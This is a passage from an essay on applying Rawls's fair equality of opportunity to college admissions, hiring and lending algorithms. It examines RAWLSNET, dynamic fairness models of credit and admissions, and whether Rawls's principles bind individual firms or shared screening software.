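The forward-looking reading recommends extra help as well as admission, and an experiment in Michigan shows how much admission can do without that help. The University of Michigan told a random selection of high-achieving, low-income pupils that they would pay no tuition or fees for four years if it admitted them. It would have covered their financial need anyway, so the offer let them know about the money earlier but didn't increase the amount. They received no advantage in admissions and no extra teaching.

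Burland and colleagues found that the offer made pupils 21 percentage points more likely to enrol at one of the university's campuses. Most of those who changed their plans would otherwise have gone to less selective four-year colleges. Their chance of graduating within four years rose by 20 points, from 42 per cent, but the offer had no effect on how many pupils had a degree after six years. Their degrees came from a more selective university, and they were just as likely to study science. But these pupils had records typical of the university's students, so they needed less help than Ruth might.

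Other trials have combined a better college with extra support. In one, an advising programme moved students to better colleges and raised the six-year graduation rate by 7.6 percentage points (Barr and Castleman, 2025). Burland and colleagues note that such trials can't separate the effect of the college from that of the support. That matters less for the forward-looking reading, which calls for both, but a university following that reading would still need to know which kind of support was worth paying for.

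### Training and reward

The argument that selection comes too late is strongest against selections that only reward people. A medal or an essay prize usually comes after the learning is over, and giving it to someone who would have won with better schooling doesn't provide that schooling. The argument is nearly as strong against selection for a senior surgical post, because the hospital needs someone who can operate now. It is weaker against medical school admissions, because a school can admit applicants who can't yet operate and then teach them.

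Many selections do some of both. A first job pays for work and also gives the experience needed for a second, which is why researchers have begun to model chains of decisions. A position's title doesn't determine how much it teaches. A law firm trainee who only photocopies learns less than a restaurant dishwasher who is taught to cook. A selector who relies on the forward-looking reading should be able to say what people will learn in the position, and whether the less prepared will get enough help to learn it.

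Even a selection that trains people reaches only those it selects, who were usually already close to being selected. The students in California's plan were in the top 4 per cent of their schools. About 600 a year enrolled at the four campuses because of the plan, but the number of lower-income students there rose by only about 100 a year, since some of the 600 displaced similar students. The current plan covers the top 9 per cent of each participating school, if a campus has space, according to Research for Action's *Admissions Redesign Profile* (2026). Bleemer simulated expanding the original plan to the top 6 or 8 per cent and concluded that even a much larger version would probably raise the share of lower-income students at the university by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

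## Correcting earlier decisions instead

If hiring comes too late to equalise opportunity, another option is to change an earlier decision, such as who gets into college, and leave hiring as it is. *RAWLSNET* presents software that calculates how much the earlier decision would have to change. Its designers accept that employers need qualified people, but they want talented people from poor families to become qualified before employers choose.

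### How RAWLSNET works

RAWLSNET uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows showing which variables influence others, plus a table of probabilities for each variable. The main example has five variables: talent (meaning innate potential), class, test score, admission to a prestigious college, and a good job. Talent and class affect the test score, test score and class affect admission, and admission and class affect the chance of a good job. The example leaves out willingness, though the designers include it in their account of Rawls.

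Fair equality of opportunity then becomes a condition on the last variable:

P(job | talent, class) = P(job | talent).

Among equally talented people, class must not affect the chance of getting a good job. The user chooses one decision she controls, in this case college admission, and RAWLSNET looks for admission rates that meet this condition while every other probability stays the same.

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose the college admits 60 per cent of applicants who pass its test and 20 per cent of those who fail, whatever their class. Among rich people, 80 per cent of graduates and 30 per cent of those who did not attend get good jobs. Among poor people, the figures are 70 and 20 per cent.

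| | Pass the test | Attend college | Get a good job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talented, rich | 80% | 52% | 56% |
| Talented, poor | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| Untalented, rich | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Untalented, poor | 20% | 28% | 34% |

The college keeps its rates for rich applicants and looks for new rates for poor ones: x for those who pass and y for those who fail. Talented poor people would need a 72 per cent chance of college to have a 56 per cent chance of a good job, and untalented poor people would need a 60 per cent chance of college to reach 50 per cent. This gives two equations:

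0.6x + 0.4y = 0.72

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.60

The solution is x = 0.84 and y = 0.54. The equations are linear because the unknown rates are only multiplied by known probabilities and added up, so a computer can solve much larger versions quickly. But RAWLSNET needs a condition for every combination of talent and background, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

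The new rates may also require more places than the college has. If the two classes are the same size and half of each is talented, the college would have to admit 56 per cent of everyone instead of 41 per cent. The user can therefore cap admissions. RAWLSNET then searches, within linear limits, for the solution with the smallest squared differences between the two sides of the condition. Its designers call this a linear programme, but the squared differences make it a quadratic programme. When they capped admissions at 50 per cent in their own example, class still affected people's chances of a good job, but much less than before.

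### Which decisions to adjust

*RAWLSNET* gives three tests for whether a user may adjust a decision in this way. The decision must affect who gets advantageous positions, come before hiring, and rest on appropriate features of the applicants. For the third test, the user sorts features into those that justify inequality (talent and ambition), those that must not lead to it (such as class, race and gender), and those that may influence decisions but don't justify inequality by themselves (such as exam scores). *RAWLSNET* treats all three tests as necessary, and a decision that passes them as probably suitable.

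The second test is meant to protect formal equality of opportunity. An employer who preferred a less qualified applicant because she was poor would breach the formal rule. If a college admits her earlier, she has a chance to become better qualified, and the employer can then choose on qualifications.

This works only if the formal rule doesn't apply to the college. In the invented example, the college admits 54 per cent of poor applicants who fail its test but only 20 per cent of rich applicants who fail it. The designers reply that a college place is not an "office", meaning a job through which society distributes unequal wealth, and that formal equality concerns only hiring. But people also compete for college places, and many defenders of the formal rule would apply it to those places too. On that view, RAWLSNET moves the breach of the rule from the employer to the college. That may still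 be worthwhile, because a college can teach the people it admits, as the evidence from Texas and California suggests.

RAWLSNET also leaves any discrimination by employers in place. In the example, poor graduates are less likely to get good jobs than rich graduates of the same college, so the college has to compensate by admitting more poor applicants. If employers followed the formal rule and gave poor people the same chances as rich people with the same education, the college would need to admit only 64 per cent of poor applicants who passed and 34 per cent of those who failed.

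### RAWLSNET's results

The designers tried RAWLSNET on data about students in India. They treated gender as the feature that must not matter, the earliest available school test score as talent, and a good salary as the advantageous position. They adjusted the decision about who received an internship.

| School score | Gender | Chance of a good salary before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Men | 50.86% | 43.06% |
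| Low | Women | 30.59% | 43.06% |
| High | Men | 61.87% | 47.76% |
| High | Women | 33.89% | 47.76% |

The condition holds exactly after the change, but the change was only calculated, and no student received a different internship. The calculation assumes internships would help new recipients as much as they appear to have helped earlier ones. If firms had chosen students who would have earned more anyway, giving the internships to other students would narrow the gap less than calculated.

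In an invented example about election campaigns, talent is innate leadership ability, and the aim is to stop a politically connected family from improving someone's chances of election. RAWLSNET may change only who gets campaign funding. The example has no exact solution, because seven of the eight funding probabilities would have to be greater than one. In the closest solution, good leaders without politically connected families have a 62.6 per cent chance of election, up from 42.3 per cent, and those with such families have a 68.2 per cent chance, down from 74.1 per cent.

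If political families are rare, far more people win elections under this solution than before, although the number of seats presumably hasn't changed. The college example has the same problem. With the invented numbers, the share of people with good jobs rises from 45.5 to 53 per cent because the network gives each additional graduate the same chance of a good job as earlier graduates had. A user could add a limit on the number of jobs, but then rich people's chances would have to fall.

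Men's chances fall in the Indian data, as expected if good salaries are scarce. A third test used synthetic staff records created by IBM. The designers treated education as talent and adjusted employees' work-life balance to equalise men's and women's chances of promotion. At four of the five education levels, both sexes had a lower chance than before. Among employees with doctorates, for example, men's chances fell from 40.19 to 34.80 per cent and women's from 36.51 to 34.80 per cent. This is levelling down, which is less defensible than the result in the Indian data. RAWLSNET allows it because its condition requires only that chances be equal, however low they are. Another linear constraint could prevent anyone's chances from falling, but there might then be no exact solution.

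The most serious weakness is in the measures of talent. Education measures talent no better here than it did in the example of the job applicants Alice and Bob, and school scores are only somewhat better. The designers acknowledge that the bias they want to remove may enter through such measures, and that their recommendations for the Indian data therefore can't guarantee fair equality of opportunity.

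The RAWLSNET paper suggests two more cautious uses. Researchers who are unsure how class affects test scores could build several networks and check whether the same policy helps in all of them. RAWLSNET can also generate "aspirational data", imaginary records from a society that satisfies the principle. If a learning algorithm still treats groups unfairly when trained on these records, biased data cannot be the only cause.

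### Models from 2018 to 2021

In RAWLSNET's network, employers keep hiring graduates at the same rates after the college changes whom it admits. In *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018) had already studied what happens if employers respond. Each student in their model has a "type", her value to an employer. A college sees her exam score and an employer later sees her grade, each of which equals her type plus random error. The employer knows how the college admits students and how types are distributed in each group, and hires a graduate if her expected type is above the cost of hiring her.

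Their version of equal opportunity requires students of the same type to have the same chance of being admitted and then hired, whatever their group. A single exam cut-off doesn't achieve this. Leaving the exam aside, suppose types average 60 in one group and 50 in the other, and a sensible employer estimates a graduate's type as halfway between her grade and her group's average. Two graduates with a grade of 70 then get estimates of 65 and 60. If the employer hires only when the estimate exceeds a hiring cost of 62, only the graduate from the first group gets the job.

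Kannan and colleagues proved that the college can solve this by withholding grades and setting the same high cut-off for everyone. Graduates from both groups are then worth hiring on average, so employers hire from both. But if the college reports informative grades and employers' hiring costs vary, no rule that favours higher exam scores can achieve equal opportunity unless it admits nobody. The result depends on the assumption that colleges "do not change student types". The model therefore describes two selections in a row, in which the college sorts students but teaches them nothing of value to an employer.

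In *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, Heidari and Kleinberg (2021) considered a longer period. The society in their model has an advantaged and a disadvantaged class and can offer an opportunity, such as college, to a fixed share of people. Ability, a, is a random number between 0 and 1. A disadvantaged person who gets the opportunity succeeds with probability σa, and an advantaged person with probability σa + τ, where τ is the benefit of an advantaged background. Disadvantaged people who succeed join the advantaged class, and their children usually start there.

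The society wants only to maximise the number of successes over all generations, with later successes counting for less. Suppose σ is 0.7 and τ is 0.2. Ruth, the cleaner's daughter, has an ability of 0.8 and a 56 per cent chance of success. Clara, the surgeon's daughter, has an ability of 0.55 and a 58.5 per cent chance. A society that considered only one generation would choose Clara. But Ruth's success would also give her descendants a better start, so a society that gives enough weight to later generations may choose Ruth.

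Heidari and Kleinberg call this socioeconomic affirmative action. Depending on the model's parameters, it is either temporary or continues in every generation, in which case the disadvantaged class shrinks towards nothing. The model does not require equal chances of an offer for people of equal ability. That would mean accepting disadvantaged people whose probability of success was lower by the full τ, and the society accepts a lower probability only as far as future successes justify. The conclusion also depends on treating class advantage as constant over time and the same for everyone. In the model, families can change class, but a college place doesn't increase anyone's ability.

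Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether a fair lending rule helps the people it is supposed to protect. Take the earlier bank, which earns £100 on each repaid loan and loses £600 on each default. It breaks even if an applicant has about an 86 per cent chance of repaying. Now suppose that repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. For an applicant who repays with probability p, the average change is

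50p − 100(1 − p) = 150p − 100,

which is positive if p is above 67 per cent. At 75 per cent, a loan costs the bank £75 on average but raises the borrower's score by 12.5 points. At 50 per cent, it costs the bank £250 and lowers the borrower's score by 25 points.

A bank that cares only about profit refuses both applicants and so never lowers a group's average score. Statistical parity may force it to lend to more people in the disadvantaged group. That helps the group if the new borrowers' chances of repaying are between 67 and 86 per cent, but if too many are below 67 per cent, the group's average score falls. Liu and colleagues found that both parity and equal true positive rates (selecting the same share of each group's future repayers) can raise, lower or not change a disadvantaged group's average score. In some cases, only parity lowers it. If the bank underestimates how likely the group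 is to repay, either rule is less likely to cause harm.

This model does include growth, since a successful loan improves a borrower's position for the next application. But it covers only a single round, assumes that rejection leaves people's scores unchanged, and requires the bank to know how much each loan would change the borrower's score. Liu and colleagues point out that a bank with this knowledge could do better by directly raising the disadvantaged group's average score, as long as the loss of profit stayed acceptable, without using either fairness measure.

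### Lending as an investment

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) focuses on the applicants with chances between 67 and 86 per cent, and calls such people investment candidates. Lending to them is unprofitable today, but a loan would probably improve their scores. Jabbari and Wang require the gap between the two groups' average scores to stay below a chosen limit, and define the price of fairness as the share of the lender's best possible profit lost to this requirement.

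The price can be close to 100 per cent in a single round, even if the groups' scores have almost the same distribution. It can be small over many rounds, because investment candidates who repay become profitable customers. In a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, a policy of investing in such candidates reduced the gap between groups and earned more than a policy that maximised profit in each round.

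This seems to remove the conflict between fairness and profit, but the proof needs favourable conditions. Scores have a maximum, and most people worth lending to eventually reach it. One version of the proof assumes that such people rarely default, and another lets the lender make several loans to each person before updating that person's score, so that luck averages out. The lender can also make any number of loans, so everyone worth lending to can have one, and there is none of the competition for scarce places that made equal opportunity hard to achieve. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that college admissions have a limited number of places and that their model has no such limit.

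Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, found that giving even slight weight to fairness can earn back what it costs a lender. In their model, the lender starts from its most profitable cut-off and lowers it a little for the disadvantaged group. The new borrowers cost it almost nothing because they are close to the break-even point. Those who repay will be profitable next time, and the lender can refuse those who default. A fairer policy can therefore be at least as good for both sides once the population has changed, and better for one of them. In tests on American credit data, policies that gave fairness only a small weight did worse on this comparison than some fairer ones.

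This result depends on scores rising after repayment and on what the lender counts as a cost. A lender that wants to minimise mistaken decisions of either kind may gain when a borrower defaults, because her lower score makes her easier to classify as a bad risk. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn that a gain for the lender doesn't show that borrowers are better off. They call one of their fairness measures Rawlsian because it minimises the burden on the worst-off group. This measure resembles the difference principle more than fair equality of opportunity, since it doesn't compare people of equal talent.

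Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, proposed "qualification gain parity", which requires the average total gain in qualifications over the whole process to be the same for each group. They split any difference in gains into a direct effect of the decisions, a delayed effect through people's changed circumstances, and a remainder due to the environment alone. This could help a college tell whether the difference comes from its admissions or from what happens to students afterwards, but only if the college can reliably measure qualification gain, which the method assumes. Equal gains also leave any initial gap between groups unchanged. If one group begins with an average score of 60 and the other with 50, and both gain 20 points, they are still 10 points apart.

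### People who are rejected or never apply

A lender may want to track people's growing qualifications, but it sees repayments only from people it has lent to. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, showed that equality among accepted applicants doesn't guarantee equality in the whole population. A lender could accept only the most reliable people from each group and see identical repayment rates, however unequal the groups were. Nor can it use this data to check whether true positive rates are equal, because it accepted every repayer it observes, so the rate is always 100 per cent for each group.

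The obvious remedy is to use a model to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but prediction errors can hide a real gap between groups. Suppose 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would repay. The lender rejects 60 per cent of B, and its model overestimates the repayment rate of those rejected by 33 percentage points. This raises B's apparent rate by about 20 points (0.6 × 0.33), from 40 to 60 per cent, so the groups look equal.

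Valdrighi and colleagues estimate this error from people accepted in earlier rounds, giving more weight to those who resemble the people now being rejected. Their algorithm limits the true gap by keeping both the apparent gap and the estimated error small. The gap can be measured in the share of qualified people in each group, the accuracy of decisions or true positive rates. In partly simulated tests, the algorithm did about as well as one that was given every true label. The method allows qualifications to change over time but assumes that the link between people's features and their qualifications stays the same. The lender must also have accepted some people like those it now rejects, which may mean making risky loans to gather data.

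Some people are missing from the data because they never apply. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator in which approvals encourage further applications from the same group, and wealthier groups apply more. It simulated 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting differences based on American income data. They then trained software to lend under several fairness rules.

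| Aim of the lending software | Final wealth gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.50 million |
| Equal true positive rates | 1,087 | 7.44 million |
| Equal average wealth | 46.5 | 4.91 million |

Equalising true positive rates did little to reduce the wealth gap. Creditworthy men and women who applied had similar chances of getting a loan, but men started richer, applied about four times as often and received about four times as many loans per person. Towards the end, fewer and fewer women were getting loans. The measure covers only applicants, so it remained satisfied as women dropped out. It would also miss Fishkin's girl in Florida for the same reason.

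The rule that equalised average wealth nearly closed the gap while keeping about two thirds of the maximum profit. But in the simulator, default doesn't reduce a borrower's wealth, so generous lending can harm only the lender, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that harm to borrowers was the main danger. Palit and colleagues also kept each person's risk of default constant in their experiments, so borrowers became richer without becoming more likely to repay. Equal wealth is also a different goal from Rawls's.

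### When a place builds ability

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to modelling a developmental opportunity. People in its model are either "high type" or "low type", depending on their potential for success. A college admits high types first, and attending gives both types the same high chance of being a high type afterwards. People who don't attend have a much lower chance. The next generation starts with the resulting mix of types.

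The college admits the same share of high types from each of two equal-sized groups, and the same share of low types, so it satisfies equalised odds in every generation. If the college has places for 30 per cent of people and attending works 90 per cent of the time, both groups tend towards having 27 per cent high types. Luck can push the groups apart for a while, especially when they are small. Gaps last longer when college is more effective, because the group that is ahead keeps more of its advantage.

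A small change to the model makes inequality permanent. Suppose that people who miss college have a slightly better chance of success if they belong to the group with more high types, perhaps because successful members help others find jobs. If two identical groups start out and one moves ahead by luck, the gap never closes. Suppose also that people who miss college cannot become or remain high types without this network advantage. With the same numbers as before, an advantage of 15 percentage points is then enough to exclude the other group from college completely. The leading group ends up with all the college places and 60 per cent high types, while the other group has no high types.

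This is a strong argument against treating equalised odds as a version of Rawls's principle, because a college can satisfy the measure perfectly while one of two originally identical groups loses all its prospects. It is less useful as a forecast, because Pokharel and colleagues chose a simple model to isolate the effects of luck and networks. They note that luck matters less in large populations such as university applicants. In a second simulation with a continuous scale of ability, a small network advantage again produced a lasting but less extreme gap.

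The models differ in what a successful application can change, and therefore in how much they can say about developmental opportunity.

| Model | What a selection can change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Employers' beliefs | Students' ability |
| Heidari and Kleinberg | A family's class | How ability is distributed |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth and willingness to apply | Risk of default |
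| Liu and colleagues, Jabbari and Wang, Valdrighi and colleagues on delayed costs | Scores, and so the chance of success | The chance of success at each score |
| Lear and Zhang, Valdrighi and colleagues on unseen labels | Qualifications, as the user defines them | The rules by which they change |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Ability | The effect of college |

A borrower's credit score may rise because she has learned to manage money, or because she was reliable all along and now has the record to show it. The models of lending treat both cases alike, but the loan has developed an ability only in the first case.

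All these models also require an estimate of how much a college place or a loan changes the person who gets it, and most of them assume a number. Estimates from studies of admissions in Texas and California vary so widely that a college using RAWLSNET would get very different admission rates depending on which study it used.

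## Whether the principle binds a single decision-maker

Rawls wrote his principle for the basic structure, a society's main institutions taken together. A college, a bank or an employer is only a small part of that structure, so it could ask why equalising applicants' chances is its job. This objection would apply even if a college knew exactly how much a place would help each applicant, and even if selections came early enough to help people develop.

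### What one employer can change

On a strict reading, no single employer can satisfy or violate the part of the principle that requires equal prospects. Suppose 10,000 people from rich families and 10,000 from poor ones, all equally talented and willing, want to enter a profession that has 200 employers with 50 posts each. If every employer hires 25 people from each class, everyone has a 50 per cent chance. If one employer instead gives all its posts to rich applicants, the chances become 50.25 and 49.75 per cent. That employer has probably breached the requirement of open positions, but the two classes still have almost the same prospects.

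Suppose that 199 of the employers each appoint 30 rich people and 20 poor ones. Society then violates the principle whatever the last employer does. If it appoints 25 of each, rich people have a 59.95 per cent chance and poor people 40.05 per cent. If it appoints only poor people, the figures are 59.7 and 40.3 per cent.

*Relative notions of fairness* reads Rawls similarly, describing his broad view of equality of opportunity as "not really about fairness in decision making", since equal funding for schools, for example, does not change any school's admissions policy. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) goes further, criticising researchers who appeal to principles for society's basic structure when they need ones for individual actions. If a bank charges Black customers more than white ones for the same loan, an ordinary rule against discrimination explains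 what is wrong without a theory of the whole society.

*Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) similarly questions whether it is appropriate to build Rawls's entire theory into a consumer text-messaging app. It also points out that the attempt it examines ignored Rawls's order of priority. It concludes that the designers misapplied the theory, but leaves open whether the theory itself is flawed.

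### Software that a whole sector shares

The arithmetic changes if all 200 employers use the same screening software. If the software leads each to appoint 30 rich people and 20 poor ones, the chances across the profession are 60 and 40 per cent, and one update to the software could close the gap. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the basic structure now includes such software, so Rawls's principles apply to it. His examples include systems that influence who gets bail, welfare, public housing or a loan, and which job advertisements people see.

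Gabriel finds two grounds in Rawls for applying principles of justice to an institution. The first is that the institution helps maintain "background justice", the conditions that keep people's dealings with each other fair over time. Many separate market transactions can together leave some people so poor that they must accept whatever terms the rich offer, so a just society needs institutions that counteract this. Software that allocates credit or welfare now plays part of this role. The second is that the institution profoundly affects people's life chances.

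The argument works well for credit scores that many lenders share. It is weaker for software that only one employer uses, which may matter greatly to the people it rejects but hardly affects the prospects of a whole class. Even if an institution belongs to the basic structure, that doesn't settle what it must do individually. Rawls was concerned with how institutions "fit together into one system", and one institution can make up for another's faults, as the college in RAWLSNET does for biased employers. Gabriel acknowledges that researchers still need to work out what fair outcomes would be in practice. He also sees a possible conflict between treating individuals consistently and giving groups similar outcomes.

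Rawls thought everyone has a duty to support just institutions. For systems outside the basic structure, Gabriel suggests only that this duty requires people who create new technology to deploy it in ways that don't undermine such institutions. A small employer would then have some responsibility for equal opportunity, without having to achieve it through its own appointments.

### Acting justly in an unjust society

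What this duty requires is less clear when the institutions are unjust. If the government neglects the schools that poor children attend, employers might inherit some of its responsibility, but Rawls's principle doesn't specify how much. The principle belongs to what he called ideal theory, which describes a just society on the assumption that nearly everyone does what justice requires. We can use it to work out what kind of schooling Ruth, the cleaner's daughter, should have had, but not what a hospital owes her if she never had it.

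Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that fairness measures repeat this fault on a small scale. Researchers imagine a fair world, pick a statistic that would be equal across groups there, and adjust their software until that statistic is equal in the actual world. The method does not consider why the groups differ, how the adjustment will affect them, or who is responsible for putting things right.

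In American higher education, the gap in representation between white and East Asian students and the gap between white and Black students both violate statistical parity. But East Asian students do well despite a history of discrimination, whereas discrimination helps explain the low numbers of Black students. A university that simply closed both gaps would treat very different situations alike.

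Closing a gap can also hurt some of the people it is meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a test on data from graduate admissions in computer science. The software had to admit men and women at the same rate without using applicants' gender, so it favoured subfields that attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction. This lowered the chances of women who applied to work on machine learning, where women were scarcer.

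They also reinterpret the proofs that fairness measures conflict. Applicants' features X and true labels Y result from many people's actions over many years, while the current selector controls only the predictions Ŷ, so they take the proofs to show that one selector acting alone cannot remove every disparity at once. The example of the 200 employers shows something similar about Rawls's principle.

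The criticism is more damaging to statistical parity than to Rawls. He at least identifies an unfair cause of unequal prospects, class of origin, and proposes remedies such as better schools. But his principle does not specify who should act if the government fails to. Fazelpour and Lipton prefer Elizabeth Anderson's approach of starting with a particular injustice, looking for its causes and then working out who should change them. An ideal of fairness is still useful in this approach, as a hypothesis about what would solve the problem.

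In Ruth's case, the hospital would ask why she has had fewer hours in the operating theatre than Clara, the surgeon's daughter. If its senior surgeons gave Clara more operating time because they knew her mother, the hospital should correct that itself. If Ruth's medical school was too poor to train her properly, the hospital can say that the government should have funded it. Finding the cause doesn't settle how much the hospital must do when the government won't act. Fazelpour and Lipton acknowledge that selectors still need a framework for deciding when to intervene.

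### How much a selector should pay

The narrow view of equality of opportunity in *Relative notions of fairness* may require an employer to collect better data about applicants, but the chapter doesn't count this as a cost because better data also helps the employer choose well. On the broad view, the government should subsidise anything extra that employers have to do. Only the middle view, which discounts differences due to past injustice, makes decision-makers bear the cost of disadvantages they may have done nothing to cause.

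A university might have to pay for summer classes for new students from poor schools, or for introductory courses that assume less knowledge. An employer may never recover what it spends. Suppose it spends £10,000 training a recruit, who then brings in £4,000 a year more than she costs. If she leaves after two years, the employer has lost £2,000, and her next employer gets a trained worker without paying for the training. The middle view may still require the first employer to hire and train her. A public subsidy would share the cost more fairly and would not put generous employers at a disadvantage against their rivals.

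The middle view also requires a lot from a single decision-maker. Under the broad view, government spreads its help over childhood, but a university that holds the middle view has to compensate for eighteen years of disadvantage when it admits someone. The chapter describes expecting a bank to make a large loan that the borrower can't repay as extreme, but presents the middle view as more reasonable for an insurer, which might ignore the extra cost of a customer's existing illness. One relevant difference is that an insurer can spread the cost among all its customers, while a borrower who defaults suffers much of the harm herself.

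The chapter gives error rates some moral weight by asking the same question of who bears the burden. If a lender wrongly refuses far more creditworthy people in one group than in another, those people bear the burden of its poor information. Requiring the lender to collect better data shifts some of that burden to it. But more data about applicants won't equalise the error rates if one group has less secure jobs and nobody can predict who will be laid off.

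### From Rawls's principles to one bank

In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) tries to derive a fairness measure for a particular bank from Rawls. He admits that Rawls was describing a whole society. But he argues that companies belong to society and help shape it, and that a society cannot live by Rawls's principles if only its government follows them. He concludes that the principles also apply to smaller decisions.

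He then applies fair equality of opportunity to decisions about access to positions, mainly in hiring and education. Ideally, a selector would check whether class has any causal effect on who gets in, but reliable causal models are scarce, so he recommends a form of statistical parity instead. He applies the difference principle to most other decisions, including loans.

1. The difference principle requires making the worst off as well off as possible.
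2. A lender does most harm by giving people loans they can't repay, as the simulations by Liu and colleagues suggest.
3. The bank should therefore focus on equalising false positive rates, which means lending to the same share of each group's future defaulters.

In a study of mortgage applications, Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained software to approve Black applicants at nearly the same rate as others. The number of Black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494, but their average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000, and the overall false positive rate rose by 362 per cent. Buijsman would accept the less accurate software if it left Black applicants better off overall. He suspects it would not, but Zou and Khern-am-nuai did not report how many of the newly approved Black applicants were likely to default.

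The same method leads to a different measure in medicine. If missing a cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm, a hospital should equalise the rate at which its software misses the disease.

In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Herman Veluwenkamp present this as a model of how to justify a measure. They concede that the earlier paper did not defend its choice of Rawls's theory, beyond mentioning the theory's influence. Their only comment on applying a theory about society to the bank is that Rawls's ideas apply beyond the institutions he had in mind.

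Buijsman's argument for that step is not strong enough. If the government can't achieve justice alone, companies must do something to help, but it doesn't follow that each company's decisions must satisfy Rawls's principles. A welfare system works only if people pay their taxes, yet nobody has to check that her own payment benefits the worst off. A bank might likewise do its part by paying taxes and obeying fair lending laws. Buijsman himself says one may not expect a company to tackle unequal education, although doing so is central to fair equality of opportunity. He needs some way to decide which parts of the theory apply to companies.

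Rawls's theory changes when Buijsman applies it to a bank. Rawls identifies the worst off across the whole of society, and many of them will never apply for a mortgage. Buijsman suggests that a bank may have to consider disadvantaged groups among its own applicants. That is sensible, but a policy that helps the poorest applicants may do nothing for people who are too poor to apply.

A separate problem with the third step is that equal false positive rates don't always make a disadvantaged group as well off as possible. Take a group of 60 people who would repay a loan and 40 who would default, and suppose again that repaying raises a credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. Under one policy, the bank lends to 30 of the repayers and 4 of the defaulters. The false positive rate is 10 per cent, the same as for its other customers, and the group gains a total of 1,100 points.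 Under a more generous policy, the bank lends to 45 repayers and 6 defaulters. The false positive rate rises to 15 per cent, above that of other customers, but the group gains 1,650 points. *Measuring the right thing* allows for such cases by saying that the bank could then maximise the group's financial position directly, but a bank that can do that doesn't need the fairness measure.

Even if every step were sound, the bank's duty would come from the difference principle rather than fair equality of opportunity. The boundary between the two is unclear, since someone may need a loan to go to university or start a business. Buijsman leaves organisations partly free to decide which principle covers a decision, so a bank could choose between statistical parity and equal false positive rates by choosing how to classify its loans. His most useful advice is to check whether lending leaves poor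 borrowers better off, which a bank has reason to do whether or not Rawls's principles apply to it.

### How much depends on one contest

Fair equality of opportunity doesn't determine what rewards go with each position (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It could therefore hold in a society where a single test decided almost everything. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with a variation on the warrior society in which all children grow up in warrior academies from birth, so nobody has better training than anyone else. A child with a gift for scholarship or craftwork still has a complaint, because only fighters can succeed.

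Fishkin's remedy, opportunity pluralism, is a society with many different goals worth pursuing and many paths to them. No single authority would control those paths, and as few goods as possible would depend on beating other people. He judges a bottleneck, such as a test that many careers require, by its severity and its legitimacy. It is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if failing it is an absolute bar instead of a mild disadvantage. It is legitimate if there is a good reason for it. Jain and colleagues think severity should usually take priority, so even an accurate and well-justified test deserves attention if too much depends on it.

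Suppose ten employers each interview 20 per cent of the same applicants. If their judgements are independent, about 11 per cent of applicants get no interviews (0.8¹⁰). If all ten use the same score and the same cut-off, 80 per cent get none. The average applicant gets two interviews in either case, and each employer could have the same selection rates and error rates for every group, so an audit of one employer would not show the difference. Real employers look for similar things, so their judgements will fall between these extremes. But Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 report that more than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies used the same résumé-screening service.

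"Algorithmic Pluralism" extends Fishkin's idea to software. One algorithm can be enough for pluralism. The paper's example is a rich society in which a single algorithm gives 99 per cent of people a good life and excludes a different 1 per cent each year. This society has the pluralism that matters because everyone has repeated chances. A hundred different algorithms that always chose the same people would not provide it.

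This approach gives regulators more to do than individual firms. An employer that rejects people with gaps in their work history can't tell whether its competitors reject them too, but a regulator could collect results from all the employers. Jain and colleagues propose that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission do this, and that competition authorities consider intervening when rivals share an algorithm. A firm can still help by using its own criteria, or by choosing at random among applicants its software can't reliably distinguish. Doing so also benefits the firm, because firms that share a ranking compete for the same recruits.

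Pluralism does not by itself give rich and poor people equal prospects. Suppose the ten employers each interview 30 per cent of rich applicants and 10 per cent of equally talented poor ones. If they use a shared score, they all choose the same people, so the shares who get at least one interview are also 30 and 10 per cent. If they judge independently, those shares rise to 97 and 65 per cent. Many more poor applicants get an interview, but the gap grows from 20 to 32 percentage points, and rich applicants still get three times as many interviews on average.

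Some bottlenecks should also remain strict. If a sound test shows that someone can't perform surgery safely, she should not get a second chance at a hospital with lower standards. Under Fishkin's approach, it would still matter what other good careers are open to her, but a hospital has little control over that.
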